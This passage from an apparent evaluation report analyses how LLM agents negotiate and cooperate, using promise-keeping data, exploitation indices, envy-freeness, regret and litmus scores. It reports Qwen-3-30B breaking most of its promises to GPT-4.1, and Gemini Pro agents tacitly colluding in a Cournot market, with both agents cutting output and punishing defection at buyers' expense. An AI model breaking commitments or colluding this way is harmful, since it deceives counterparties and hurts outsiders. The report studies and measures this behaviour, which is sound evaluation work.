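In self-play, both players have the same strengths and faults, so it is hard to tell which player's behaviour caused a failure. Pairing the model with different partners helps, but each pair has to play in both orders because roles can matter as much as the choice of model. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, swapping which one was the seller shifted the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues found that who opened the conversation mattered even when the partners had the same goal. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 on average when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its weaker partner's less precise way of describing the maze.

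Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku-4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on the 20 Mutually Dependent boards, in Pay-for-Partner mode and in both orders. P-Red always moved first. The table adds the normalised joint reward. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B in the first order, this is (0.0 + 8.0)/140 = 0.06.

| P-Red | P-Blue | Contract | Average scores | Normalised joint reward | Promises P-Red kept | Promises P-Blue kept |
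|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Haiku-4.5 | None | 69.5, 60.5 | 0.93 | 43 of 55 | 41 of 41 |
| Haiku-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | None | 63.0, 70.5 | 0.95 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | None | 0.0, 8.0 | 0.06 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | None | 51.5, 3.2 | 0.39 | 6 of 102 | 34 of 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | Prog-Trading | 54.0, 47.2 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | Prog-Trading | 65.2, 48.5 | 0.81 | – | – |

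GPT-4.1 scored about 70 when paired with Haiku-4.5 and almost nothing when paired with Qwen-3-30B on the same boards. Since GPT-4.1 can play these boards well, its low scores with Qwen-3-30B must have come from the interaction between the two agents.

The promise counts explain most of the difference between the two orders. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 79% of its promises, which often gave Qwen-3-30B the chips it needed to finish. Qwen-3-30B kept only 6% of its own, so GPT-4.1 was nearly always stuck. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen-3-30B kept none of its promises and GPT-4.1 kept 27%, so both players usually failed. Wyse and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's failure in this order to Qwen-3-30B rejecting its offers, but Qwen-3-30B also broke 31 promises, so the rejections can't be the whole explanation.

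How often GPT-4.1 kept its promises also depended on its partner. It kept 78% of them as P-Red with Haiku-4.5, but only 27% in the same role with Qwen-3-30B. A model's defection rate in self-play therefore doesn't describe how it will treat every partner.

The Gini coefficient would make the worse order look fairer. That order's average of 8.0 points over 20 boards is 160 points in total, or about two finishes by Qwen-3-30B. If games that end (0, 0) count as equal, the average coefficient is about 2 × 0.5/20 = 0.05. In the other order, Qwen-3-30B's 1,030 points probably came from 13 to 15 finishes, nearly all in games GPT-4.1 didn't finish, which gives an average coefficient of at least 0.3.

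When GPT-4.1 played Haiku-4.5, it broke 22% of its promises in one order and 30% in the other, while Haiku-4.5 kept all of its own. GPT-4.1 finished 7.5 to 9 points ahead, and Haiku-4.5 scored 7 to 9.5 points less than the 70 it averaged in self-play. Normalised joint reward was at least 0.93, so a reader who saw only the total and the small gap in scores would not have noticed the broken promises.

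Enforced Prog-Trading contracts raised the total for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B from 0.06 to 0.72 in one order and from 0.39 to 0.81 in the other. Both models could therefore negotiate useful agreements and follow a route once payment was certain. Most of the original failure came from broken promises, though mistakes in the contracts may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

Prog-Points contracts did not help, with totals of 0.03 and 0.28. On these boards, a player loses 10 points by supplying the two chips a partner needs, so a selfish player gains nothing overall by helping in return for 10 points or less.

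Qwen-3-30B lowered its own score by breaking promises, so it failed both to cooperate and to play well. As P-Red, it averaged 51.5 points when it could break its promises to GPT-4.1 and 65.2 when the contract prevented this. Each refusal saved it a chip worth 5 points, but it reached the goal more often when the contract enforced cooperation.

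## Choosing further measures when the three are not enough

Joint reward, the Gini coefficient and the no-interaction baseline describe how a game ended for its two players. An evaluator may also need to know whether a strong agent took advantage of a weak one, or whether the two agents did well by making someone else worse off. Answering these questions requires other measures, and usually more data than the final scores.

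### Whether a stronger agent takes more than its due

An *exploitation index* compares a player's reward with what a fair division would have given it, so the evaluator first has to choose a fair division. A Princeton senior thesis, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses Nash's solution, the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains, when agents divide items or negotiate a diplomatic accord. When they fund projects together, it uses *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which each party pays in proportion to its benefit. If a project costs 90 and is worth 80 to one party and 40 to the other, the first pays 60 and the second pays 30.

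A simple index of this kind, which is not the thesis's own formula, divides the excess over the fair reward f by the gain available to the pair:

(r1 − f1) / (R_max − B)

On the Asymmetric board where P-Blue needs one red chip, Nash's solution is (105, 35) and the available gain is 70 points.

| Rewards (P-Red, P-Blue) | P-Red's index | P-Blue's index | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 0) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
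| (75, 65) | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| (85, 35) | −0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |
| (115, 25) | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |

A positive index means a player got more than its fair reward. The two indices sum to the share of the available gain minus 1, so a negative sum means the pair wasted points. In the third row, neither player exploited the other, but P-Blue's detours wasted 20 points.

A paper that reports such an index should state which fair division it assumes. At (75, 65), P-Blue took 30 points too many under Nash's solution, but P-Red took 5 too many under a rule of equal totals.

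In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, using the same three kinds of game as the thesis. They ranked the models by their scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. More capable models raised joint efficiency but also took more surplus from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current models. Giving a model more computing time to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining, and greater capability did not always help in highly competitive games.

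The weaker player can gain more from a smaller share if the total grows enough. If the total gain rises from 40 to 70 and the weaker player's share falls from 50% to 40%, that player gets 28 instead of 20. If the share falls to 25%, the player gets only 17.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, so evaluators should report the weaker player's gain in points as well as the index.

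The type of game matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when the agents differed in capability. But the thesis had found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic accords, and the accords game seems to be the same as treaty bargaining. It is therefore unclear how well treaties protect a weaker agent.

Who gains depends on more than capability. In the supply-contract negotiations of Liang and Xu, buyers in self-play captured 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Both sides ran on the same model, so a gap in capability can't explain these differences. The most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' leading models, keeping only 27% of the surplus. Evaluators should average a model's index over both roles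 to separate its strength from the advantages of a role.

### Whether people notice a worse agent

In games, researchers know what each outcome is worth to the players. In a test with real goods, they have to rely on prices and on people's own judgements, which may differ.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals people carried out.

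Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

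The agents' owners barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), people rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the rankings don't show that people could tell the difference. But 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus, and all the participants were volunteers from one company.

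A better price does not prove exploitation either, because a fair price depends on what the item is worth to each side. For example, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus bargained for the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30. If the buyer would have paid up to $100, a price of $65 splits the gain equally, so Opus got a fair price. If the buyer's limit was $70, the equal-gains price is $50, and Opus got $15 too much. To compute an exploitation index for real trades, an evaluator has to collect both sides' limits before bargaining starts.

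Anthropic also found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once it accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. Instructions did matter in Liang and Xu's negotiations, where the degree of patience stated in the prompt explained 90% of the variation that the study's design could account for in how agents split the surplus.

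### Whether a player would prefer the other's bundle

When players value the same goods differently, one may prefer the other's share even if their rewards are equal. A division is *envy-free* if each player values its own bundle at least as much as the other's. A bundle's value to a player is the sum of that player's values for the goods in it.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods. Player A values them at 45, 20 and 35, and player B at 35, 40 and 25. The table adds the joint reward and the Gini coefficient. The highest possible total is 120.

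| A gets | B gets | Values | Normalised joint reward | Gini coefficient | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) | 0.71 | 0.03 | None |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) | 0.58 | 0 | A envies B |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | 0.92 | 0.09 | A envies B |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) | 1.00 | 0.17 | B envies A |

In the second row the values are equal, but A would rather have B's good, which is worth 45 to A. The first row is slightly unequal but envy-free. It leaves a good unused, as does every other envy-free division in which both players get something. If the players hand out all three goods, each needs a bundle it values at 50 or more to avoid envy, and no split gives both players that much. Avoiding envy can therefore lower the total, just as pursuing equality can.

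Unlike the Gini coefficient, the envy test doesn't need a common scale, because it never compares one player's values with the other's. It is most useful when agents divide items that they value privately. In CT-Bench, a point is worth the same to both players, so only an equal split is envy-free and the test provides no information beyond the Gini coefficient.

### Whether a player could have done better by playing differently

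*Regret* is the most a player could have gained by changing only its own strategy, while the other player's strategy stayed the same:

regret = (best reward available against the partner's strategy) − (actual reward)

Regret measures how much more a player could have got by acting differently, given what its partner did. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 2 each, but either could have got 3 by defecting, so each has a regret of 1. Two defectors get 1 each, and either would have got 0 by cooperating alone, so their regret is 0. Since regret can be low even when both players do very poorly, it should be reported alongside joint reward and can't replace it.

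Checking every possible strategy is rarely practical when agents negotiate in free text. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a user's choice of model as the move. The agents bargain in pairs over items they value differently, and the average results form the payoff table of a larger game, called a *meta-game*. A user's regret is then the gain from switching to the best available model. In an equilibrium of the meta-game, which may be a mixture of models, no user would gain by switching.

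We can build a small table of this kind from the CT-Bench results on Mutually Dependent boards without contracts. Each number is the row model's average score against the column model. Scores between different models are averages over both roles, and self-play scores come from the normalised joint rewards given earlier.

| | Against GPT-4.1 | Against Haiku-4.5 | Against Qwen-3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
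| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 70 | 2 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 62 | 70 | Not tested |
| Qwen-3-30B | 30 | Not tested | 6 |

A user whose agent will play against GPT-4.1 or Haiku-4.5 has almost no reason to prefer one of those two models over the other for their own agent. Choosing Qwen-3-30B against GPT-4.1 has a regret of 62 − 30 = 32 points. If GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B were the only choices, there would be two equilibria in which both users pick the same model. Both would get 61 points with GPT-4.1 but only 6 with Qwen-3-30B. The second is an equilibrium only because of a 4-point difference over 20 boards, which could easily be chance, but it shows that two users can both have zero regret and still score very little.

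Smithline and colleagues compared nine versions of language models with agents trained by trial and error and agents that followed fixed rules. They measured total value and envy-freeness at the equilibria, and resampled the games to estimate uncertainty. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Measured regret depends on which strategies the researcher includes, so it is a lower limit on the true regret, and a table of only accommodating models can miss such weaknesses.

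### Which goal a model favours when total and equality conflict

In CT-Bench, players can share 140 points in many ways, so they rarely have to give up points to be equal. Researchers need a different kind of test to find out what a model does when equality requires giving up points.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models assign four workers to four tasks in each of 30 periods. A worker's pay depends only on the size of the task, while the company earns the task's size multiplied by the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19. Each model was told to maximise revenue and minimise differences in total pay, but not how to weigh the two. Equal pay costs the company about 30% of its highest possible revenue.

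The *litmus score* is calculated from a plot where each run is a point, with revenue on one axis and the gap between the highest-paid and lowest-paid worker on the other. A line joins the most equal assignment to the most profitable one. The score is how far along this line the point closest to the run lies, from 0 (equality) to 1 (efficiency).

Fifteen of the 16 models scored below 0.35, so they leaned towards equality. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and Claude 4.5 Opus 0.01. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the exception, at 0.69.

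The formula has a weakness that Fish and colleagues do not discuss. It uses both axes in their original units, and the revenue axis is much longer, as we can estimate from the published settings:

1. Task sizes average 60. From smallest to largest, the four tasks in a period average about 15, 35, 65 and 125.
2. Giving larger tasks to more productive workers earns about 15 × 1 + 35 × 7 + 65 × 13 + 125 × 19 = 3,480 per period, or 104,400 in total.
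3. With equal pay, each worker's tasks add up to 1,800, so revenue is 1,800 × (1 + 7 + 13 + 19) = 72,000. The revenue range is therefore about 32,400.
4. The pay gap runs from about 0 to 30 × (125 − 15) = 3,300.
5. Each axis counts in proportion to the square of its range, so the pay gap determines only 3,300²/(3,300² + 32,400²) ≈ 1% of the score.

The litmus score measures almost entirely revenue. Assigning tasks at random earns about 72,000 on average, so a model that did this would usually score close to 0, as if it had chosen equality. Rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 before computing the score would fix this.

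Two other scores help rule out such mistakes. The *competency score* measures how well a model does when told to pursue only revenue or only equal pay. It was at least 0.92 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the low litmus scores probably reflect a choice. The *reliability score* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus score between runs. Claude 4.1 Opus had an average litmus score of 0.19, which looks like a compromise between revenue and equal pay, but it seldom made one. Every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its reliability was only 0.65.

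Hosseini and Khanna compared models' choices with people's, which Fish and colleagues did not do, but they used a different task. They asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. Each model answered ten problems from an earlier experiment with people, 100 times each. People often chose the division that made the value each person received as equal as possible. The models rarely chose it unless it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody preferred another person's share. When a problem included money that could make up for differences, all the models except GPT-4o tended to favour a high total value over fairness.

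By this test, the models of 2024 favoured efficiency over equality more than people did. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were tested in both studies, and all three leaned towards equality in *EconEvals*, with litmus scores of 0.07, 0.16 and 0.33. One likely reason is that the *EconEvals* instructions state equal pay as a goal, while the division task doesn't define fairness. In the division task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal division when they chose from a list instead of producing their own, so they may have preferred equality all along but failed to work out which division achieved it.

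Answer length can also change the result. When Shi and colleagues limited models to one sentence before each allocation, efficiency rose and fairness fell, for example from 0.59 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3.

Newer models still differ from people in which divisions they accept as fair. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), both groups accepted envy-free divisions most often, but the models were less willing than people to accept divisions that met only weaker standards. One such standard is the *maximin share*, the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods and then receiving the worst bundle. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none of those that met only the maximin share standard. A claim that models are more or less fair than people should therefore specify the kind of fairness, the instructions and the format.

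### Who pays outside the game

Two agents can score perfectly on all three measures by harming people outside the game. The standard example is a *Cournot market*, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 15 minus their total output X. If each maximises its own profit given the other's output, both produce 5 units. The price is then 5 and each earns 25. If they maximise their joint profit instead, each produces 3.75 units, the price rises to 7.5 and each earns 28.1.

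On each unit, buyers gain the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay. The first unit is worth almost 15 and the last is worth the price, so their total gain is the area of a triangle, X²/2. The table also includes the case where one seller keeps to 3.75 units while the other produces 5.625, its most profitable response.

| Outcome | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Normalised joint reward | Gini coefficient | Buyers' gain | Total for everyone |
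|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller acts alone | 5 | 50 | 0.89 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Both restrict output | 7.5 | 56.3 | 1.00 | 0 | 28.1 | 84.4 |
| One breaks the agreement | 5.6 | 52.7 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 43.9 | 96.7 |

When both sellers restrict output, their joint reward is at its maximum, they split it evenly, and each earns more than the 25 it would get without cooperation. The sellers gain 6.3 together, while the buyers lose 21.9. When one seller breaks the agreement, all three of the sellers' measures get worse and the buyers recover most of their loss.

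Language models can reach this outcome. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents running on Gemini Pro play a repeated game with these payoffs, in separate sessions with no way to communicate. Both started at 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. When the researchers forced one agent's output up to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first reduced its output.

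Yao and colleagues say this cooperation reaches the social optimum, because they count only the players' payoffs. This report adds the buyers, who lose if the two players are treated as sellers. The result also depended on the prompt. Agents that maximised only the current round's profit played the ordinary equilibrium, while the cooperative agents had learned from their instructions that the game was not zero-sum. Even the cooperative agents stopped holding back near the end, when there were no later rounds in which to punish them.

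Harm to outsiders is their gain when the agents act independently minus their gain in the actual outcome, which in this example is 50 − 28.1 = 21.9. A researcher can also include outsiders in the joint reward and divide it by the highest possible total for everyone, which is 112.5, at a price of 0. Restricting output lowers this normalised total from 0.89 to 0.75, while the sellers' own figure rises from 0.89 to 1.00. Both calculations require a model of how the outcome affects outsiders. If no such model is available, a test like the one Fish and colleagues include for pricing agents can at least measure how far the agents' behaviour moves from competition towards collusion.

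CT-Bench has no outsiders, so its joint reward counts everyone the agents affect. Evaluators who use the same three measures for agents that set prices, bid in auctions or divide up customers should add a measure of harm to outsiders.

### More measures and more ways to choose a flattering one

A longer list of measures gives researchers more chances to find one that makes their method look good. Suppose two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Measures based on the same rewards are correlated, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

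Choosing which measures to report can mislead even when none of the results are due to chance. In CT-Bench's Pay-for-Partner games, Prog-Trading contracts have the higher joint reward and Prog-Points contracts have the higher pass rate on the baseline test, so a researcher who favours either type could report only the measure that supports it.

Using fewer measures would hide such conflicts instead of resolving them. In the study by Qian and colleagues, for example, humans and GPT-4o agents earned similar totals but bargained quite differently. It is better to choose one primary measure before running any games, based on what the agents are for. If an agent represents one user, the primary measure might be that user's gain over the no-interaction baseline. The paper can still report the other measures as secondary results, including those that make the method look worse.

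Researchers should also publish both players' rewards and baselines for every game, along with the board, the roles and the models. Readers could then recompute all three measures and try a different rule for games that end (0, 0). They now have to infer the rule CT-Bench uses for those games. Readers would also need the outcomes the players could have reached to calculate an exploitation index, and games in which the player used other strategies against the same partner to calculate regret.

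Fixing the primary measure in advance prevents researchers from choosing it after seeing the results, but the measure can still be a poor one. In the Cournot market, researchers who committed to the sellers' joint reward would report a perfect score of 1.00 without measuring how the buyers fared.
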